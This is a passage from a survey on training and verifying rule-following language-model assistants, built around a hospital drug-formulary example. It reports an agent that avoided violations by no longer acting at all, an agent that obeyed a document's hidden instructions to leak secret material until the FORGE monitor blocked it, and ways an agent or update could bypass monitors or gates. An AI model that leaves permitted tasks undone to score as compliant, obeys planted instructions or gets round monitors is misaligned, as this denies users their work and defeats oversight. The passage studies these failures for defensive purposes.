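Using the verdicts to filter successful runs added little, because most of those runs were already compliant. The verdicts helped much more in choosing which runs to use as the rejected examples in the training pairs. When none of the rejected runs contained a forbidden action, 31.9% of the trained model's runs contained one. The rate was 20.2% when 55% of the rejected runs contained a forbidden action, and 10.3% when all of them did. The number of pairs doesn't explain this difference. When Yu cut the last version to 73 pairs, the same number as in the version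 whose rejected runs were all compliant failures, the rate was 6.2%.

The point at which Yu cut the rejected runs may also matter. Cutting them at a random turn left 16.9% of runs with a forbidden action, compared with 9.2% in the matching training run that cut them at the forbidden step. With only one training run of each, the difference could be chance. If it is real, the hospital could benefit from ending each rejected answer just after the off-list drug, so that DPO doesn't also make the harmless text that follows less likely.

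Yu used the same rules to label the training data and to count violations in the test. But AgentDojo separately records whether each attack achieved its goal, and Yu didn't use those records to train the last version. In those records, successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%, which is good evidence that the agent became safer.

The improvement also extended to attacks and tasks that weren't in the training data. With a new style of attack, forbidden actions fell from 37.7% of runs to 11.0%. When Yu left the office tasks and their rules out of training, the rate on those tasks still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of this drop came from tools that the office tasks share with the travel tasks, but forbidden file deletions became more common. Yu also wrote some of the rules knowing what the attacks would attempt, so the results may be worse against attacks the rules didn't anticipate.

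### Compliance by doing less

After training, the average share of tasks completed rose slightly because gains on office tasks outweighed a large loss in the travel setting. There, the agent's completion rate on tasks that required it to change something fell from 64.3% to zero because it no longer created calendar events.

Yu examined 41 situations in which the agent could use a tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. The untrained agent took the permitted action 8 times, the forbidden one 23 times, and neither 10 times. The trained agent took the permitted action 10 times, never took the forbidden one, and took neither 31 times. It could at least sometimes tell permitted payments and emails from forbidden ones, but it never booked hotels or created calendar events.

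According to Yu, the model needs examples of both permitted and forbidden use of each tool to learn that only misuse is discouraged. The compliant runs contained no legitimate payments, and the trained agent made far fewer payments on new tasks. Having both kinds of example isn't always enough, though, since the runs included 25 legitimate calendar events. The hospital's training answers should therefore include correct recommendations of listed drugs that resemble off-list ones. The hospital should also count how often the assistant recommends any drug at all.

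A second test, with an airline's customer service agent, shows that a violation rate can be misleading. Before training, 88.5% of the agent's actions that changed a record broke a rule. The best fine-tuned version reduced this to 46.8% and completed 40.0% of the tasks, some of which had also been in its training data. After DPO on the verdicts, the agent had no violations because it changed nothing in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably those that called for no change to the bookings.

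### Tracing denials to rules before training

Every denial in Yu's system includes the identifier of the rule that caused it, so Yu could look for bad rules before training on their verdicts. This involves replaying the untrained agent's runs through the code and listing the actions the code denied even though the user had asked for them. If one rule caused several of these denials, it is probably wrong.

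Yu found faults in all three settings. A travel rule allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for some change, which the code detected by looking for twelve words such as "schedule" and "update". One user wrote "add an event", and "add" wasn't on the list. A banking rule denied a payment the user had requested, because the account number was in a bill and not in the user's message. An office rule denied calendar events when the user hadn't stated details such as the title or participants.

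These faults affected the training data. The filter rejected 71 successful runs for containing a forbidden action, but in 26 of them the user had requested that action. Yu trained with the faulty rules anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how much fixing them would have helped.

This check would suit the hospital. Before the first round, a pharmacist could read a sample of the answers that failed the formulary check, grouped by the rule they broke. If many good answers broke the same rule, the hospital should fix that rule before using a corrector to rewrite those answers and training the assistant on the results.

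### Plans that a program accepted

*Governance Records as Supervision* tested a simpler loop, with no corrections and an unusually reliable verifier. Its main experiment used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. When something changes partway through a plan, the model has to write a new one. An existing program, VAL, works through the new plan and accepts it only if every move is legal and the blocks end up in the right place.

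Qwen3-14B can reason at length before answering or answer immediately. In an early trial where it answered immediately, it made eight attempts at each of 24 puzzles and found no acceptable plans, so there was nothing to train on. With reasoning, it found an acceptable plan for 24 of 32 puzzles. Those 24 plans became the training data to teach the same model to answer immediately.

Training raised the number of correct immediate answers on 80 new puzzles from 1 to 57. With reasoning, the untrained model got only 30 right and took 56 times as long. Learning the format can't explain much of the gain, because 71 of the untrained model's 80 immediate answers already had the right form. Eight more training runs on the same plans each gave between 45 and 70 correct answers. The gain is therefore reliable for this puzzle and these 24 plans, though a different set of plans might work better or worse.

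### Cleaner targets and luck in training

The same project also asked whether it mattered that VAL had chosen the plans. For the 24 puzzles, the model had produced 52 plans in the right format, some of which didn't work. VAL, the model itself and an arbitrary rule each chose one plan per puzzle, and each set trained a separate copy of the model. These are the results on 160 new puzzles:

| Who chose the plans | Valid plans out of 24 | Correct after the first training run | Average over eight more runs |
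|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 64% | 39.0% |
| The model | 20 | 43% | 35.8% |
| An arbitrary rule | 15 | 34% | 27.3% |

After the first run, VAL's choices looked clearly better than the model's own (p ≈ 0.000002). In the eight further runs, they did better six times and worse twice, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.37). VAL's choices also did better than the arbitrary rule's in six of the eight runs, but the difference narrowly missed the significance threshold set in advance (p = 0.07).

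The first p-value was so small because it accounted only for chance in the choice of test puzzles. It showed that one trained model was better than another, but not that retraining on the same data would give the same result. Models trained on VAL's plans averaged from 25% to 60%, depending on the run. Many published comparisons of training methods use a single run of each, so differences of ten or even twenty points can be less reliable than they look.

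Wrong examples may still be harmful. VAL's set and the model's own set differed in only four plans, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. The averages also rose with the number of valid plans. In experiments with code, *The Verifier is the Curriculum* found that the purity of the accepted answers mattered. But with a few dozen examples, random variation between training runs can outweigh the benefit of removing the last few errors. If the hospital compares two verifiers by training on their accepted sets, it should repeat each training run several times.

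In a preliminary evaluation by the project, VAL crashed because it couldn't load a file it needed, and the scoring program counted each crash as a bad plan. The project had to withdraw the results, but it had stored the models' answers and could score them again once the program was changed to stop on unexpected errors.

Separate experiments on repairing workflow plans tested more rounds, with stopping rules set in advance. On one set of tasks, the number of correct repairs out of 80 rose from 12 to 44 after the first round and to 62 after the second. Most of the second gain came from one kind of fault, for which correct repairs rose from 0 to 15 out of 20. On another set, a third round raised the number of correct repairs only from 33 to 35 out of 48. The rule required four more repairs to continue, so the loop stopped. On a third set, the model got all 128 cases right after one round, so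 another round could not improve the score.

### Comparing the three loops

| | CAPE | Yu | *Governance Records as Supervision* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of failed outputs | Corrected, then used as examples | Rejected side of pairs | None |
| Training runs behind the main result | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Evidence besides the training verifier's verdicts | Final-answer accuracy in the judged domains | Task completion and attack success | None, but VAL checks the requirement itself |
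| Main doubt | The parser may explain the gain, and the named models don't match any release | The agent partly complies by not acting | One puzzle and one set of 24 plans |

The planning experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from its own verified outputs and then succeed much more often on new tasks. Its verifier has little chance of being wrong, so the result applies more to the formulary than to contraindications. Yu's controls show that a model can learn something from failed outputs that it would miss if they were filtered out.

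Only CAPE tests correction, the step that most distinguishes it from earlier loops. Its experiments can't separate the benefit of correction from the benefit of a better parser. A better test would use the same questions and parser for three models: one trained on accepted answers alone, one on pairs of accepted and failed answers, and one on accepted and corrected answers. The hospital could run a small version of this test with its formulary questions, training each model several times and counting useful answers as well as violations.

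## Showing that the requirement is met: tests, runtime checks and proofs

After training, the hospital has to decide whether its assistant is good enough for doctors to use. It can't rely on the loop's pass rate, because training pushed the assistant towards whatever the loop's verifier accepts. The final test needs questions that nobody has used to train the assistant, choose between rounds or repair the specification. A parser and judge from outside the loop should check the answers, and pharmacists should label a random sample, including answers that passed.

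### What a clean test shows

Suppose the assistant answers n questions without breaking the rule once. If its true violation rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

About 300 tests with no violations therefore support a claim that the violation rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the hospital wants to allow one violation and still claim a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 4,740 tests. It has to choose the number of tests and allowed violations in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

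Testing several models causes a similar problem. If ten models each have a true violation rate of exactly 0.1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets through 2,995 tests without a violation. The final test should therefore be run on only one model, chosen beforehand.

The limit applies to future use only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions doctors will ask. Ten rewordings of each of 300 cases make 3,000 questions, but they may provide little more evidence than 300 would. The limit is also an average over all questions. If 1% of them concern children's doses, a test of 2,995 questions will include about 30 on that subject, and even 30 clean answers are compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10% in that group. The hospital should test such groups separately.

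The model and its settings must also stay the same. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to a single prompt. They found no harmful answers at one temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and four at a higher temperature. Their limits apply to one fixed prompt. Asking 2,995 different questions once each instead gives a limit on the average failure rate across questions, which can be low even if the assistant usually gets a particular question wrong.

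Random testing takes a very large number of tests when violations are very rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that it takes about 10 million tests to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 100,000 direct tests of one fine-tuned model produced eight failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 16 per 100,000.

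The method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* needs fewer tests because failures follow patterns. It learns which kinds of question often produce failures, then samples those more heavily. If the hospital tests questions about kidney failure ten times as often as doctors ask them, it can count each violation on those questions as a tenth of a violation. The estimate still depends on sampling every kind of question on which the assistant fails.

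Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of rare failures. Their algorithm searches for harmful continuations of a prompt and adds up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. Each continuation is a different way to fail, so the total can't exceed the true probability of failure. The bound can prove that a violation is possible even when random tests find none, but it can't show that violations are rare.

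### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

The calculation so far assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier flags 2.5% of the test answers, and that it catches 95% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. If the true violation rate is v, then

0.025 = 0.95v + 0.01(1 − v)

which gives v = (0.025 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or about 1.6%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges, using error rates measured on answers that people have labelled.

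The corrected violation rate is sensitive to those error rates. If the 1% comes from 5 wrongly flagged answers out of 500 good ones, its 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The corrected rate could then range from 2.2% down to 0.2%, before allowing for chance in the test itself. With violations this rare, labeling more good answers may improve the estimate more than adding test questions.

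*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Reusing the same error rates for another model also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models' answers, which is doubtful after a round of training. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids the division. This method predicts the human label from each of the judge's verdicts, averages the predictions over all answers, and adds the average error of those predictions on a human-labelled sample.

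A report of no violations needs correcting too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations and argues that, without independent human data, such a result puts no upper limit on the true failure rate. Human labels can show what share of violations a judge catches. If it catches a fifth, 2,995 answers without a flag support an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate, five times the limit for a perfect judge.

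Some judges can decline to give a verdict when they are unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the exact version of the limit above also applies to the error rate among the verdicts a judge does give. The hospital could let its judge decide the clear cases and send the rest to pharmacists, but it would have to measure the judge's errors on the clear cases separately.

### When every clause has to hold

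An assistant can score high on every clause and still break at least one in many of its answers. If the specification has twelve clauses and the assistant meets each one 99% of the time, independently, then 0.99¹², or 88.6%, of its answers meet all twelve. For 99% of answers to comply fully, it would have to meet each clause about 99.92% of the time.

Violations often occur together, which raises the share of answers that comply fully. If all twelve clauses always failed on the same answers, 99% of answers would comply fully. In the worst case, where no two clauses fail on the same answer, 88% would. The hospital should therefore count fully compliant answers directly and use the scores for single clauses to decide what to repair.

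Repeated updates can also make a model worse at meeting one clause while its average score improves. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses rules for deciding whether a revised system should replace the current one. Suppose the hospital accepts a new version of its assistant if the score on each kind of question falls by no more than two points from the previous version. Five updates could then lower the score on children's doses by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the first one, or with the best score so far, prevents these losses from adding up.

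Hamm and Zhang tested this with a language model that revised prompts for a set of reasoning tasks. When the acceptance rule looked only at the average, at least one category got clearly worse in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. With either fixed comparison, this happened in none of 30 runs. The losses were not visible in the final prompts, so a test at the end would have missed them, but users would have encountered them while the prompts were being revised.

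Their guarantee holds however the new version was produced, so it also covers fine-tuning. It requires either fresh test questions for each decision or a hidden test set used to report only whether the new version was accepted. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes. With twelve categories and 1,000 questions in each, their formula allows each estimate to be off by up to 5.9 points, so the score in a category could fall by up to the tolerance plus 11.7 points. The guarantee is useful against slow decline, but it can't replace a test of whether the violation rate is below 0.1%.

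### What a runtime check adds

Because training can't promise that the next answer will comply, Bhat and colleagues argue that a guarantee for each input needs a check while the model is in use. If 2.5% of the assistant's answers break the rule and a runtime check catches 95% of those, 0.125% of its answers will be violations that get through. The same check does much worse on its own:

| Share of all answers | Check alone, 35% violations | Training and check, 2.5% violations |
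|---|---|---|
| Violations that get through | 1.75% | 0.125% |
| Answers blocked | 33.9% | 3.4% |
| Good answers among those blocked | 0.65% | 0.98% |

The table assumes that the check wrongly blocks 1% of good answers. Training would cut the share of the doctors' questions that need another attempt or a pharmacist from a third to a small fraction, but more than a quarter of the answers blocked after training would be good ones.

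The 0.125% depends on the check catching 95% of the violations that remain after training. This is unlikely if the hospital also used that check to train the assistant. Before training, 35% of answers break the rule and the check misses 5% of those, or 1.75% of all answers. Training might remove nearly all the violations the check catches and none of those it misses. If 2.5% of answers still break the rule after training, the check would catch violations in 0.75% of answers and miss them in 1.75%, as many as before training.

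The runtime check should therefore use a different parser or judge from the training verifier, and the hospital should measure how much it catches on the trained assistant's answers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly argues that checks on AI agents can fail together if they rely on the same underlying model, and that developers have to measure the failure rates again whenever they replace the model.

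The hospital also has to decide what happens after a block. Bhat and colleagues' system shows the model which rule it broke and lets it continue from there. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution". The checks run alongside the model's reasoning and interrupt it only when they find a violation, but actions that change a record have to wait for the result. On the agent safety benchmark, checks based on the written rules increased token use by 7%. Adding checks based on each user's request raised the share of safe outcomes from 58.3% to 72.3%, but used 32% more tokens than running the model without checks.

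They also analysed when such feedback helps, using a simple model in which each step of the reasoning either complies or doesn't. Missed violations only reduce the benefit of feedback, but false alarms can do harm because the language model may respond by making a good answer worse. This gives the hospital a reason to test what the assistant does after a false alarm. If it replaces a suitable drug with a worse one from the list, a fixed message referring the doctor to a pharmacist would be safer than another attempt.

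### Constraining the format

Software can prevent violations of some requirements while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, the software works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the output has to be a form with certain fields, the model can't leave one out or add another, provided it finishes before reaching its length limit.

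Ball cites OpenAI's figures on how well its models follow complex JSON schemas, which define the structure of a data record. An earlier GPT-4 model scored below 40%, while a later GPT-4o model using OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature scored 100%. The figures come from different models, so they don't measure the effect of Structured Outputs alone, but a score of 100% is expected when software removes every invalid continuation.

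The hospital could use this for the formulary by allowing only listed names in the field for the recommended drug. However, a constraint can replace a visible violation with a mistake that is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant gives a 97% probability to a drug that isn't on the list, 2% to a suitable listed drug and 1% to an unsuitable listed drug. Blocking the unlisted drug raises the probability of the unsuitable one from 1% to about 33%. Training can raise the probability of the suitable drug before the constraint applies. The field also needs an option for "no suitable drug on the list", and any free text beside it needs its own check.

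### Stopping forbidden actions

When an assistant can act as well as write, a monitor outside the model can check each action before it takes effect. FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues built to enforce their Datalog rules, records which messages and documents may have influenced an action, applies the rules to that record, and either allows the action or blocks it with an explanation. This enforcement doesn't rely on the model to detect an attack or recall a rule.

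The monitor is guaranteed to block every action the rules forbid, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. An agent that can open its own network connection, for example, can bypass the monitor. The guarantee does not cover whether the rules match what was intended.

In a small test, an agent read a document containing hidden instructions to send top-secret material to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent obeyed the hidden instructions in all five trials. With FORGE, it never leaked the material and still completed the legitimate task every time. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Yu also used, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Excluding attacks in which the agent tried a forbidden action but FORGE blocked it, the rate was 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written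 reply, which the monitor didn't examine.

On AgentDojo, the protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5% and lengthened the average run from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds. With a stricter set of rules, which blocked any important action once the agent had read untrusted material, 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks.

Blocking can also make an agent more successful. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in simulated airline customer service and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. These agents needed to follow the rules to complete their tasks, and the explanation of each block gave them a chance to correct a mistake. On AgentDojo, the rules probably blocked many actions that legitimate tasks required. The monitor usually reached a verdict in less than a millisecond.

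Much of the remaining delay comes from blocked attempts that the agent has to repeat. In a system that looks up drug labels, agents were supposed to get approval before each session. FORGE blocked 40 requests over 15 runs, the agents then asked for approval, and the average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds. An agent trained to ask first would avoid most of that delay, although Palumbo and colleagues didn't test this. The monitor would still be needed, because a trained agent may still attempt a forbidden action. But the monitor can only stop actions, so it can't correct an agent that has learned to do nothing.

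### What a proof covers

Code and proof checkers have an advantage over learned judges when someone searches through many outputs for one that passes. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, generated random short programs and chose the best either by running each one or by using a deliberately crude learned scorer that looked only at which instructions appeared. With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by running them gave the right output on 83% of the test inputs. Accuracy with the scorer peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 10%.

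In a larger set of programs, the quality of the scorer's choices levelled off instead of collapsing, and among real language model judges the stronger one held up better. The danger of sampling more attempts therefore depends on the judge. A correct proof checker avoids it because it rejects every false proof, no matter how many attempts are sampled.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, as with the Lean proofs for the phone company's rules. For the hospital, the most useful statement would be about the program around the assistant, because nobody can feasibly examine a large language model's answer to every possible question. Someone could prove that this program never shows an answer if the parser's list of recommended drugs includes one that isn't on the formulary. The proof would cover every question, including malicious ones, and would still hold after the hospital retrained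 the assistant.

The proof would also remain valid if the parser missed a drug and the doctor saw an off-list recommendation, if the formulary file was out of date, or if the program blocked every answer. All of these problems would matter to the hospital.

Some requirements have no adequate formal statement. Reddy M and Karmakar give the example of a claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody yet knows how to translate into a form a proof checker can settle. The requirement to explain a contraindication is similar.

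### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Three theoretical papers from 2026 examine systems that update themselves and use an automatic gate to decide what to accept. Their conclusions, which sound discouraging for any training loop, depend heavily on their assumptions.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. The theorem allows an update to be any program, including one that runs for an unlimited time or calls the gate. For example, an update could run the gate on itself, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either verdict would be wrong.

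Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove the problem. Hiding the gate makes such an update harder to construct, but one still exists. A gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements will never accept a false improvement, but it will also reject infinitely many real ones. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that relies on a person's judgment.

The guarantee holds again if the gate runs each update for a limited time and considers a limited number of updates. A program can then try them all and find any improvement among them, but "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit. Suppose a system solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each update makes it fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another at any speed. After five updates, all accepted by the gate, its score has risen to five, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks.

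An ordinary fine-tuning loop avoids the impossible case, because the assistant writes answers of limited length and doesn't run the hospital's gate. The assistant can still get worse in ways that a limited test doesn't detect. If the hospital tests only single questions, several rounds of training could improve first answers while making long conversations worse. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. For the hospital, this would mean testing whole conversations every few rounds.

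Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change in a very long series of changes to a model's parameters. A fallible classifier, such as a learned judge, classifies each change as safe or unsafe from some of its features. If safe and unsafe changes can look alike, lowering the classifier's false acceptance rate also makes it accept fewer safe changes. To keep the total risk finite over an endless series, the classifier has to become ever stricter, and under the usual ways of tightening it, the expected number of safe changes it accepts also stays finite.

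A sound verifier, which accepts only changes it can prove safe, avoids this limit. In Scrivens's main example, a gate screens a million proposed changes, and its false acceptance rates must add up to no more than 1. The best possible classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while the verifier accepts about 500,000.

The number 87 depends on how well the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of change. In the example, their typical scores are only one standard deviation apart. For ten rounds and a total risk of 0.1, the hospital could then accept only about one good model in ten under the same formula. If more testing moved the typical scores three standard deviations apart, it could accept about seven or eight in ten. Scrivens also says that a classifier may be adequate for a hundred decisions or fewer when the risk budget is generous. The theorem is therefore far from its most restrictive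 for a hospital that runs a few rounds, but not for one that lets a model update itself every hour.

Sound verifiers for changes to a language model are also at an early stage. Scrivens's method accepts any change small enough that the model's behaviour can't move past a safety limit, given a bound on how sensitive the behaviour is to such changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small, old language model, all 50 accepted changes were safe, but only in the sense that the model didn't become much worse at predicting text. The sensitivity bound was an estimate with a safety margin, so this was not a complete proof. As test evidence, 50 safe results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

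A system's score can rise because it finds acceptable solutions more often, or because its rules change so that they accept solutions to more tasks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two effects in an experiment where a search procedure repaired small logic programs by changing their operators. When the procedure could change all the operators, it could solve 2,187 tasks. Trying the repairs in order took an average of 1,094 verifier calls per task, while using each counterexample to rule out later candidates took about 10 and solved the same tasks. When only some of the operators could be changed, no search could solve more than 81 tasks.

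Lu's experiment used no language model, but the distinction applies directly to the hospital. If the formulary check rejects every answer that continues an off-list drug, only a change to the specification, not more training, can make an acceptable answer possible for a patient who must stay on one. The pass rate may rise after such a change even if the assistant hasn't improved, so the hospital should run the old model through the new check before comparing the two models.

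Lu also shows that if a check gives the right verdict at least two thirds of the time on every input and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 83 runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repeated calls to one language model judge don't meet both conditions. Voting also doesn't make the check accept anything new.

The hospital may want to make several claims about its finished assistant, and they need different evidence:

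| Claim | What could support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This output meets the specification | A code check or a proof for the formulary; a pharmacist, or a judge with known error rates, for contraindications | The parser may have missed a drug, or the judge may have made a mistake |
| Fewer than 0.1% of answers to questions like those in the test break the specification | 2,995 clean tests on fresh, random questions, with more to allow for violations the verifier misses | Doctors may ask different questions, and a rare group may do much worse |
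| No input can lead to an output that breaks the specification | A proof about the program around the assistant, if every output passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate; no number of tests is enough | The program may rely on a faulty parser, or block useful answers |
| The assistant does what the hospital intended | Pharmacists who compare answers with the original requirement without seeing the verdicts, and who keep doing so in use | Pharmacists may disagree or overlook a problem, and the requirement may change |
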